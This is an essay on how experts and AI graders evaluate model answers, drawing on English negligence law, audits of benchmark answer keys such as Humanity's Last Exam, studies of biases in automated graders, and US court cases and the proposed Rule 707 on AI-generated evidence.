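English negligence law has a rule for cases in which experts still disagree. John Bolam, a patient at a London psychiatric hospital, agreed to electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor did not give him a muscle relaxant or have staff restrain him, and the convulsions injured him badly. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

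Under the Bolam test, judges cannot choose sides in a medical controversy. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, two consultants suspected tuberculosis but did an exploratory operation in case the patient had Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The operation damaged a nerve and paralysed one of her vocal cords. Experts disagreed about whether the consultants should have waited for test results. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a judge could not find them negligent merely by preferring one respectable body of opinion to another.

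Taken literally, the test would let a profession excuse any bad habit that enough of its members shared. The House of Lords limited it in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho had severe breathing difficulties in hospital, and the doctor whom the nurses called did not come. He later suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The case depended on whether a competent doctor would have put a tube in his windpipe before the arrest, and the experts disagreed. The court held that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, for example because it ignores an obvious risk. It added that judges would seldom do so, and it did not do so in Patrick's case, which his family lost.

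In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not warned a pregnant woman with diabetes about a serious risk of vaginal birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant, whatever other doctors usually disclose. By the same reasoning, a panel of doctors should not alone decide whether a chatbot has told a patient enough. Patients could help write that criterion.

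### Scoring two disputed answers

The rules organisers might use to settle a disagreement can give the same answer opposite scores, as with the Thai candidate's essay. In a hypothetical medical case, a model recommends a targeted pill for a patient with advanced lung cancer. The pill matches the tumour's mutation, but the record does not say how fit the patient is. One oncologist accepts the answer because doctors often give such pills to patients who are too frail for chemotherapy. Two others reject it because the model should have asked about the patient's fitness before recommending anything.

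| Rule | Lung-cancer answer | Thai bar answer (pass mark of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Fails, two to one | Passes, two to one |
| A senior expert decides | Depends on the expert | Depends on the examiner: 1, 7 or 8 |
| Accept any responsible view | Passes | Passes |
| Report the spread | One of three accepts | Marks from 1 to 8 |

Majority voting is a good way to remove random mistakes. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. That calculation assumes a right answer exists. In the lung-cancer case, the vote would mostly measure how many cautious oncologists the organiser happened to recruit. A majority can also outvote the only grader who has noticed a dangerous drug interaction, so graders should exchange reasons before votes are final.

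A senior expert can correct mistakes consistently and break a tie between two doctors, which a majority vote cannot do. But if neither doctor has made a mistake, the senior expert's decision is just one more opinion, with more authority than it deserves. Charles Smith's reputation gave his opinions that kind of authority in Ontario. The senior expert should see the doctors' reasons but not their names, write down reasons for each decision, and be free to declare both views reasonable.

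Accepting any responsible view applies the Bolam test to grading. It prevents a model from losing marks for siding with one respectable school of thought, and German exam law protects students in a similar way. But in a large enough panel, someone will accept almost any answer. If each of five graders has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a bad answer, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is 41%. An organiser who uses this rule therefore needs the Bolitho limit too. The grader who accepts an answer should give a reason, and someone should check whether that reason takes account of the facts and the obvious risks. The Bolam test refers to a body of opinion rather than one person's view, so it also helps to require evidence that other practitioners agree with the grader, such as a published guideline.

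The Bolam test also serves a different purpose from most AI evaluations. It protects a doctor from blame when the profession is divided. A hospital deciding whether to let a model advise patients doesn't need to be fair to the model, so it could reasonably reverse the rule and count an answer as safe only if no responsible expert objects. Both the lung-cancer answer and the Thai essay would then fail. That rule would be too strict for measuring a model's general ability, since human experts would often fail it too. Accepting any responsible view is fairer for a benchmark that compares models.

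Graders who pass every defensible answer can also miss inconsistency. A model might recommend immediate treatment for one patient and further tests for another whose case is the same, and some qualified experts would support each recommendation. An organiser can detect this by asking the model the same question several times in different words.

Organisers should report the spread whichever rule they use for the main score, because it preserves the most information. If three graders mark 1,000 answers and all accept 700, all reject 100 and disagree about 200, a reader can see that the score lies between 70% and 90%, depending on how the disputed answers are counted. But a hospital manager given only a range still has to decide what to do, and probably knows less about the dispute than the graders. Organisers should therefore also give the reasons for the most serious disagreements and state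 which rule they would apply to the decision at hand.

### Graders from the wrong country

Some disagreements arise because the graders work under different laws or in different health systems. A lawyer's competence is closely tied to a jurisdiction, so most legal benchmarks use experts qualified in the relevant one. The experts for *LEXam* held Swiss law degrees, and the two graders of *GreekBarBench* (2025), who reached an alpha of 0.74, were licensed Greek lawyers. An English solicitor could judge whether the Thai candidate wrote clearly, but not whether leaving out a section of the Thai code was a serious fault. In a federal country, even a licence from the right country may not be enough, since a Texas attorney has no special authority on California's employment law.

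Medical answers apply across countries better than legal ones do, since a heart attack is much the same everywhere. But countries differ in which diseases are common, which drugs doctors can prescribe and how far away the nearest hospital is. Advice to get a same-day scan may be excellent in Toronto but useless in a village without a scanner. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* therefore used cases written in Kenya, and *ClinConsensus* used cases that fit Chinese clinical practice.

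HealthBench's doctors had practised in 60 countries. This range helps identify advice that works in only one health system, but it makes the agreement figures harder to interpret. If a Kenyan doctor and a German doctor disagree about whether a reply should recommend a scan, each may be right for patients in their own country. A majority vote would then favour the practice of whichever countries supplied the most graders.

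An organiser can avoid much of this disagreement by stating the country in every question where it affects the answer and choosing graders who are licensed or have recently worked there. If the user has not said where they are, the AI may need to ask or explain how the advice varies. Doctors from several countries can judge whether it handled the missing location well, with each marking the details only for the health system they know.

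Specialists should be able to decline a question for similar reasons. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared two simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 as "comparable", mostly ones outside gastroenterology, which helped push the panel's kappa slightly below zero. The three agreed much more often on the 19 scenarios where the gastroenterologist expressed a preference. An "outside my field" option would have kept those answers from looking like disagreement.

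## Scientific answers that the evaluator could not have produced

The doctors and lawyers who disagreed about a model's answer could each have written their own, but in parts of science evaluators can no longer do that. Evaluations use graders because they are supposed to know more than the model, just as courts hear expert witnesses because they know more than the judge and jury. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed the virologists SecureBio tested in their own specialties, and physicists and mathematicians now have to judge work that few of them could have done. They may still be good judges of it, but organisers need evidence of that other than an ability to answer the question.

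### GPQA and its skilled outsiders

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts, defined as people who had a doctorate in the field or were studying for one, wrote the questions. Other experts and skilled people from outside the field then tried to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the outsiders averaged more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The experts got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes discovered afterwards.

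An official with a browser and half an hour would have been in roughly the same position as the outsiders, with little chance of telling a right answer from a wrong one. But the experts also missed at least a quarter of the questions, so a single expert's answers would have been an unreliable key. GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, contains 198 questions that two experts independently answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. This selection makes errors in the key less likely, but it also removes questions on which specialists differ.

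GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, dropped the test from its index as "saturated", meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. At that level, some of the few answers still marked wrong may be due to errors in the answer key, and finding out requires an expert who is willing to doubt the key.

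### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI set out to collect questions that models of the time could not answer. They offered $500,000 in prizes, and nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the selection. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went forward. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions. Reviewers with a graduate degree in the relevant field then chose which submissions to assess, and each question got one to three reviews in the first round. The public set has 2,500 questions, on which OpenAI's o1 scored 8%.

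The reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had suitable credentials but not much time. According to the paper, they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions would take a specialist far longer.

Testing the questions on models first also tends to concentrate errors, so a small share of mistakes among the submissions can become a large share of the test. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer. A model that answered one of these questions correctly would be marked wrong, so nearly all 3,500 would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The 5% is invented, and some attempts may have been repeats, so the 27% is only illustrative.

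FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, tried its agents on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed that some of the exam's answers looked wrong. It then had specialists in both fields evaluate the answers and the reasoning behind them. In July 2025 it estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions in these subjects, give or take 3.7 percentage points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the work combined human review with AI-backed analysis, and that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

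Phan and colleagues replied that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's estimate, if a question was counted when even one expert disagreed. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts have to object. None of these figures is exactly the share of wrong answers, because published papers and lone dissenters can both be mistaken.

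Even an 18% error rate in the answers is a serious problem for a test used to compare strong models, because a model that knew everything would score about 82%. This limit matters a great deal when the best models score 70%, though it hardly mattered when they scored 8%.

The makers announced a version called HLE-Rolling, which they can keep revising. A separate project, *HLE-Verified* (2026), systematically checked and revised the questions but still ended up with a set whose answers remain in dispute. The makers' own refined version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 led on it with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge half. The models may be better at reasoning than at recalling facts,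 or the answer key may still have more errors in the knowledge half. We can't tell which from the scores alone, so the makers should also publish an error rate for the refined questions.

### Physicists who audited the answer keys

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, audited six physics benchmarks, including the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Faculty members and graduate researchers each reviewed problems from their own subfield. On four of the benchmarks, they looked only at questions for which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and decided where the mistake lay:

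| Benchmark | Cases audited | Flawed question or reference answer | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was wrong in only 12 of the 250 cases. On PHYBench, for example, the grading software gave it no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. On HLE, most of the problems were in the questions and the key. The 86 flawed questions are 43% of the 202 physics questions in the audit. The auditors did not examine questions on which the grader had accepted an answer.

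When Ansari and colleagues dropped those 86 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. But they had picked the questions for audit because the model failed them, so removing them would have raised its score whether or not the questions were flawed. If it had earned all its original marks on the 116 remaining questions, it would have scored about 82%. The corrected score is therefore only as reliable as the verdicts of the auditors, who could see the model's answers when judging the questions. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had often solved the excluded problems correctly, so these were not just the problems it found too hard.

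The official answers to CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, were secret, so the auditors derived their own. They covered 56 of the 70 problems because they could not find enough experts in the subfields of the other 14. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on those 56 problems before the auditors had repaired any of them. Artificial Analysis had reported 32% for all 70, but the model would have scored 66% even if it had failed the other 14. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the answers were graded. They could not compare their solutions with the official ones, so errors in either set could also have contributed.

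### Experts who found errors in their own solutions

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for unpublished problems with answers that were easy to verify but hard to guess. They collected 50, and estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, got the final answer right on 49, at an average cost of under $3.

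Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of the model's answers wrong, but the specialists they consulted found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the specialists corrected these, the model's answer was right in every such case. It would be hard to recruit better-qualified evaluators than people who had chosen the problems from their own research, yet grading by their original solutions would have counted correct answers as wrong.

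These errors came to light because Astra's answers differed from the specialists'. When the answers matched, nobody had the same reason to check them again. A match is normally good evidence that an answer is right, because two people working separately are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number. But some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so they could have made the same mistake as the model.

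Chandra and colleagues also graded only the final answers, and a model can reach a correct number through a faulty argument. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used detailed marking criteria for the parts of each problem. When five models had access to tools, four completed more of the problems that called for new results, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. An evaluator therefore has to read a model's derivations to judge whether it can be trusted with them.

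### Checking an answer and producing one

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people can say offhand which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Courts depend on this too. The justices in *Joiner* could not have done the toxicology, but they could see the gap between the studies and the experts' conclusion.

Some errors in physics answers can also be found without solving the problem. One HLE question was about a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points. The rule describes the fragments at a single instant, but they can land at different times. A reader can find this gap by asking whether the fragments land together. For one TheoPhysEval problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime when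 the problem had four dimensions. The specialist who set the problem needed about a day for the new calculation, but would presumably have noticed the wrong formulas within minutes.

Other answers are much harder to check. If a model returns a single number from a long simulation, the checker may have to produce the answer again by running another simulation. A claim that a problem has no solution can be just as hard to check. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two of the TheoPhysEval problems as impossible, and an evaluator who could not solve them might well have believed it. Organisers can make checking easier by requiring models to show their working and supply any code they ran.

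A competent checker needs to know when each result applies, and should try extreme cases. On one question about a material, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted that it was a superconductor but overlooked a permitted case in which electrons cannot move between atoms. The checker also has to notice when a question has more than one right answer. One CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying how to measure the spins, and the two usual conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Other errors can be caught just by reading carefully, as when the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

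A talented theorist may be impatient with other people's algebra, so organisers should test checking separately. They could give candidates answers with planted errors, allow as much time as the real work will, and ask for the exact step that fails. Candidates should be free to say that they cannot follow a step, because an evaluator who admits this when appropriate is more useful than one who approves whatever looks plausible.

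### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, software can do much of the checking. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written is proved, and people can rely on it without understanding the argument or considering the author's credentials. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the problems that AI agents have solved, and OpenAI published a formal proof of that result.

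The program cannot check whether the theorem as written is the one that mathematicians had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may prove a true theorem that differs from the intended one. Contradictory conditions cause a similar problem. No number is both smaller than 3 and larger than 5, so any statement about all such numbers is true, and the program will accept a correct but worthless proof of it.

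A human expert therefore still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, and should also confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and contains no placeholders for missing steps. This usually takes far less time than reading the whole proof, but the expert must know both the branch of mathematics and the formal language.

The savings matter when there are many results to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves about 400 without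 it. If a careful reading takes a week, one mathematician would need nearly eight years to read those 400.

People easily miss a wrong sign, but a proof checker rejects any step that it makes invalid. But if the wrong sign is in the theorem's statement, the checker will either accept a different theorem or find no valid proof of it. The three withdrawals reflect only what somebody had noticed within a day, so they do not show that 0.4% of the manuscripts were wrong.

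Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), which is about earlier proofs, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes responsibility for the correctness of its results. Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert has to show that the evidence is reliable. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes hundreds of proofs should supply formal versions where it can and otherwise pay for independent readers.

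### More time, more checkers and experiments

The simplest remedy is to give experts enough time. Spending an hour on each of HLE's 2,500 questions would have taken 100 specialists 25 hours each. At $200 an hour, this would have cost $500,000, the same as the prizes for writing the questions. Research problems that take a day each are more expensive to check, especially compared with the $3 it costs to have a model answer one. An organiser with a limited budget can have specialists thoroughly check a random sample, then publish the error rate in the answer key.

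Specialists also need the tools they would use in their own research. A physicist who has to check an integral without software or a library is being tested on a skill that matters little to the evaluation.

Several checkers are better than one if they work separately. Ideally, each derives an answer before seeing the key or the model's response, since people following a worked solution can accept a bad step. The organiser must then decide how many objections are enough to remove a question, a choice that accounted for the difference between 18% and 25% in the HLE dispute. One objection should be enough to trigger another look, but removal should depend on the reasons for the objection. In the smallest subfields, where there may be no second specialist, an organiser could have a mathematician check the equations and a physicist from a neighbouring field check the assumptions, and state that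 nobody checked the answer as a whole.

An experiment or a new observation can settle claims about the natural world that experts cannot. One HLE question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. An anatomist could dissect a few birds, which would be better evidence than another opinion on what the literature says. Replication by a second laboratory guards against mistakes in the first. But experiments can take months, and somebody competent has to run them, so they are practical for a few important claims but not for a test with thousands of questions. The nearest equivalent for a calculation is to have someone else repeat it with different code or a different method.

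### Whether AI help carries mistakes into the check

Experts can also use AI to check AI. FutureHouse's agents helped reveal errors that HLE's human reviewers had missed, and Astra's answers led the TheoPhysEval specialists to find errors in their own solutions. An AI assistant can search thousands of papers for contrary evidence or redo a long calculation in several ways, which few experts have time to do.

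The assistant may make the same mistake as the model under test, and the expert may then take their agreement as confirmation. Asking the same model again is a weak check. GPT-5.6 Sol made the centre-of-mass mistake in all four attempts, and on another problem it four times used a wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded. A model from a different company may not be independent either. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all made another mistake on the TheoPhysEval problem with the wrong formulas, calculating lengths where the problem required areas. An expert who consulted any two of them would have seen them agree on the wrong approach.

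These examples show that models share mistakes, but not how often experts accept them. To measure that, researchers would need to give the same flawed answers to experts with and without AI help, and neither Chandra and colleagues nor Ansari and colleagues did this. In the computer-based biology study, novices who used AI were overconfident. Experts should be less overconfident, but perhaps not on questions they could not have answered themselves.

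Organisers can reduce the risk by having experts record their own verdict before they see the assistant's. The assistant is also safer as a source of objections than as a second judge, because an expert can check a particular step or paper it points to, while a bare verdict of "correct" gives the expert nothing to examine. Organisers could occasionally plant mistakes in the assistant's advice and record how often experts accept them. Even a distinguished expert who accepts most of the planted mistakes adds little to the assistant's own verdict.

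## AI models as graders

Many evaluations use an AI model instead of an expert to mark the answers, because it can mark thousands overnight for a small fraction of a doctor's fee. A program has no licence or career to examine, so most of lawyers' questions about a witness's background don't apply to it. But it can be given a test of any length, and it can't refuse. Garrett and Mitchell argued that courts should judge experts whose reasoning nobody can inspect by their results on cases with known answers, and that argument applies to a program at least as well as to a fingerprint examiner. A program can be a qualified evaluator for a particular task if somebody has measured its errors on that task and found them few enough. A high score on a medical exam is only a credential, because answering questions and marking other people's answers are different skills.

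### How an automated grader works

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. The model receives a conversation, the answer to be graded, one criterion and a prompt (written instructions). It marks the criterion as met or not met and gives a short explanation. Ordinary software then adds up the points for the criteria met and divides the total by the maximum possible.

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The criteria give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for recommending a drug that could make things worse. An answer that says to call an ambulance and recommends the drug earns 2 of 15 possible points, or 13%. If the grader overlooks the drug, the same answer scores 67%.

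Writing the criteria takes a lot of human effort. Forum AI, which builds graders from expert opinion, spent several hundred hours interviewing experts, according to Goldfarb and colleagues. The interviewers showed them real AI answers and asked what they noticed and what would have changed their verdict, which tends to reveal more than asking for general principles. Experts from different professions mostly followed the same steps. They decided what kind of response the question called for, examined how the model handled the question's assumptions, checked for signs of quality specific to the subject, and then judged the answer as a whole. The company turned these steps into written standards, each with a rating scale and a space for reasons.

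A second group of experts uses the standards to label a set of answers, and engineers calibrate the grader against the labels the experts agree on. The engineers run the grader, find the standards on which it agrees least with the experts, adjust the grader and run it again. The standards stay fixed, so nobody can raise agreement by changing what the labels mean. The engineers stop when agreement no longer improves or is about as high as agreement between two experts.

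After engineers adjust a grader many times against the same labelled answers, it may fit those answers and do worse on new ones. Organisers should therefore measure its final accuracy on labelled answers that the engineers have never used.

### How closely graders match experts

Validation studies often report a score called F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

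A grader with 45 correct flags, 10 false alarms and 5 misses has an F1 of 90/105, or 0.86. A perfect grader scores 1.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of doctors who had judged answers on HealthBench's 34 shared criteria. It calculated F1 separately for "met" and "not met" and averaged the two, which gave 0.71. Averaging was sensible because a grader that always said "met" would agree with 77% of the doctors' verdicts but have an average F1 of only about 0.44. OpenAI scored individual doctors against their colleagues in the same way, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average doctor in five of the test's seven themes.

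This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 could stand in for a typical doctor on those criteria, but weaker evidence that the verdicts were right, because the doctors often disagreed with one another. It also doesn't cover the many criteria that doctors wrote for single conversations.

Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader for GDPval, their comparison of professional work. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 71% of the time. After allowing for agreement by chance, the automated grader achieved at most about three-quarters of the agreement that the humans did.

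Earlier models had trouble grading answers in specialist fields. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had specialists in dietetics and mental health choose the better of two answers, and gave an AI grader the same pairs. The grader agreed with the specialists 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are out of date, but an organiser could repeat the experiment with a current grader in any field.

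In 2026 Goldfarb and colleagues tested Forum AI's graders on AI answers about the news. For political neutrality, the experts' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72, and the grader's F1 against their consensus was 0.86. On two measures of source quality, the experts' alphas were 0.83 and 0.69, and the grader's F1 scores were 0.81 and 0.97. Leading models without the calibration did worse than the grader on every measure of source quality, and rewriting their prompts did not close the gap.

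Alpha and F1 are different scales, so these figures don't show whether the grader agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. A program can also reach an F1 of 0.97 just by giving every item the same label, if 94% of the items deserve that label and F1 is calculated for it. Forum AI sells this kind of grading, which is another reason to want the full table of verdicts.

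### Style, length and confident wording

Automated graders can respond to features of an answer that are unrelated to its quality. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer without adding information. Of the three graders they tested, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

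However, length could still affect GPT-4's grades. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied a popular ranking in which a version of GPT-4 compared models' answers with a fixed set of reference answers. One model's win rate was 23% when it was told to be brief and 64% when it was told to be wordy. They then published a statistical correction for length, which made the ranking agree better with human users' preferences.

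A grader may also favour answers from its own model. This is hard to prove a fault, because those answers may really be better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models to recognise their own text more accurately and found that the models' preference for it grew as recognition improved, which suggests that familiarity, and not just quality, affects the marks.

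Even a modest preference for the grader's own model can change a ranking. Suppose two models each give good answers 80% of the time, and the grader passes every good answer. If it also passes 30% of its own model's bad answers and 15% of the rival's, the scores are 86% and 83%, a three-point gap between equally good models.

Confident wording can have a similar effect. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, found that graders marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even when the content was otherwise the same. In medicine that could penalise the better answer, since a careful doctor often says a diagnosis is uncertain.

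These experiments used models that few people would now choose as graders, so the sizes of the effects don't apply to current graders, but the experiments are easy to repeat. An organiser can take 200 answers that experts have marked, pad half of them or remove their hedges, and count how many of the grader's verdicts change. To test for favouritism, the organiser can compare the grader's mistakes on answers from its own model with its mistakes on other models' answers.

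### How high agreement can hide serious errors

A grader can agree with experts on nearly everything and still miss most of the answers that could hurt someone. Suppose experts have marked 1,000 answers and found a dangerous error in 20 of them:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers flagged (of 20) | 5 | 18 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged (of 980) | 15 | 48 |
| Agreement with the experts | 97% | 95% |

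Grader A has the higher agreement, but it passes 15 dangerous answers, while Grader B passes two. Choosing by agreement alone would therefore mean using the wrong grader for a safety test.

A random validation sample is also a poor way to find out which kind of grader one has. If 2% of answers are dangerous, 500 labelled answers will contain about ten dangerous ones. A grader that catches all ten could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 dangerous answers, and experts would have to read about 3,000 randomly sampled answers to find them. Planting errors in sound answers is much quicker, as with the seeded items used to test human graders.

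Some errors are also harder for a program to detect. A tenfold overdose is visible in the text, but detecting a missed diagnosis requires knowing what the answer should have contained. Criteria help with omissions that their author foresaw, but a grader that marks strictly by them will not deduct marks for a danger they don't mention.

### What judges should ask about AI evidence

American judges are beginning to encounter AI output as evidence. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) write that judges don't need to be programmers but do need to know good questions to ask. They suggest asking whether the model was designed for the use in question, whether the judge or jury understands its limits and biases, whether its output is authentic, relevant and reliable, and whether an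 algorithm has made any part of a judicial decision.

Baker and Hobart also warn judges against simply relying on precedent, because AI systems differ from one another and change over time. Judges who followed this advice would no longer admit a method just because earlier courts had. Dellefave, a litigator who summarised the chapter for the Drug and Device Law blog, does not expect a single landmark decision of the kind that settled the status of DNA analysis.

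According to Dellefave, a judge must first establish what the test covered, which might be the algorithm, the training data or the whole system. Error rates may also differ between the local population and the national or laboratory data used in testing. Purpose matters too, since a program designed to identify offenders who would benefit from an alternative to prison is probably unsuitable for deciding the length of a sentence.

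All of this applies to automated graders. A published figure for "GPT-4.1 as a grader" describes one combination of model, prompt and criteria on one set of answers. A hospital that uses the same model with its own criteria has a new grader with an unknown error rate.

### Experts who relied on AI

Courts have excluded human experts over their use of AI tools. The papers for the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, discuss several cases.

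In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, an expert used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of damages. He could not remember what he had typed, say what sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The judge tried Copilot and got a different figure each time from the same prompt. When the court asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, the response was that experts should verify them. The court found no evidence that the tool was reliable, either in general or in this case, and did not trust the expert's figures.

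The expert in *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025) used two commercial tools to estimate the value of patents. He could not explain how one calculated its scores. He understood the other, which was said to use AI, but he had weighted its inputs equally without a reason. One input was the number of inventors named on a patent, which the court considered a dubious sign of value. The court excluded his opinion. Someone who can describe every step of a program may therefore still be unable to justify it. An organiser who gives every marking criterion the same number of points is open to the same criticism.

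*Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) concerned a Minnesota law against political deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings. An expert on misinformation used an AI tool to help draft his declaration, which cited works that did not exist. Although he knew how technology can mislead people, he had not checked the citations, and the court excluded the declaration for that reason.

The court in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025) let an expert testify even though he had asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusion. He had concluded from decades of engineering experience that a splitting maul, a heavy axe for firewood, had a defective design, and he consulted ChatGPT only after finishing his report. The judge saw "little risk" that doing so had affected his method. That seems right, though ChatGPT's agreement added very little to his opinion.

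### Proposed Rule 707

All four cases had a witness to question. Rule 702 covers expert testimony, so it does not clearly apply when a party offers a program's output without an expert. The party might instead present a certificate that the record is authentic, or call the employee who ran the program.

In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman who suspected that someone was stealing her post put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope and traced it to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had tested it once by posting it to her brother. The appeals court found this enough to meet the low standard for authenticating a record. One success, taken alone, is compatible with an error rate as high as 95%, although there is plenty of other experience with AirTags.

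The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It voted 8–1 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department against. The draft, published in August 2025, covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the four conditions of Rule 702. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed something. The draft exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments".

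The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some critics thought there was no problem to solve yet. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported finding no case in which anyone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal trials. Both may be right, because generative AI is only one kind of AI, and police were using facial recognition, for example, long before it. Reported decisions also leave out evidence that nobody objected to.

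*Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (LexVisio, 2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. *Weber* and *Jackson* support that view for expert evidence, but *Gafford* involved no expert, so those rules did not apply.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aim but argued that "machine-generated" covered far more than AI and that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Others feared that it would invite parties to do without experts. In Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth answers that "the status quo already allows this". Her reply is persuasive about admission, since the rule would add conditions where few exist now. It does less to answer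 a question that Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) raises in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, which is how the other side can test AI evidence at trial if there is nobody to cross-examine.

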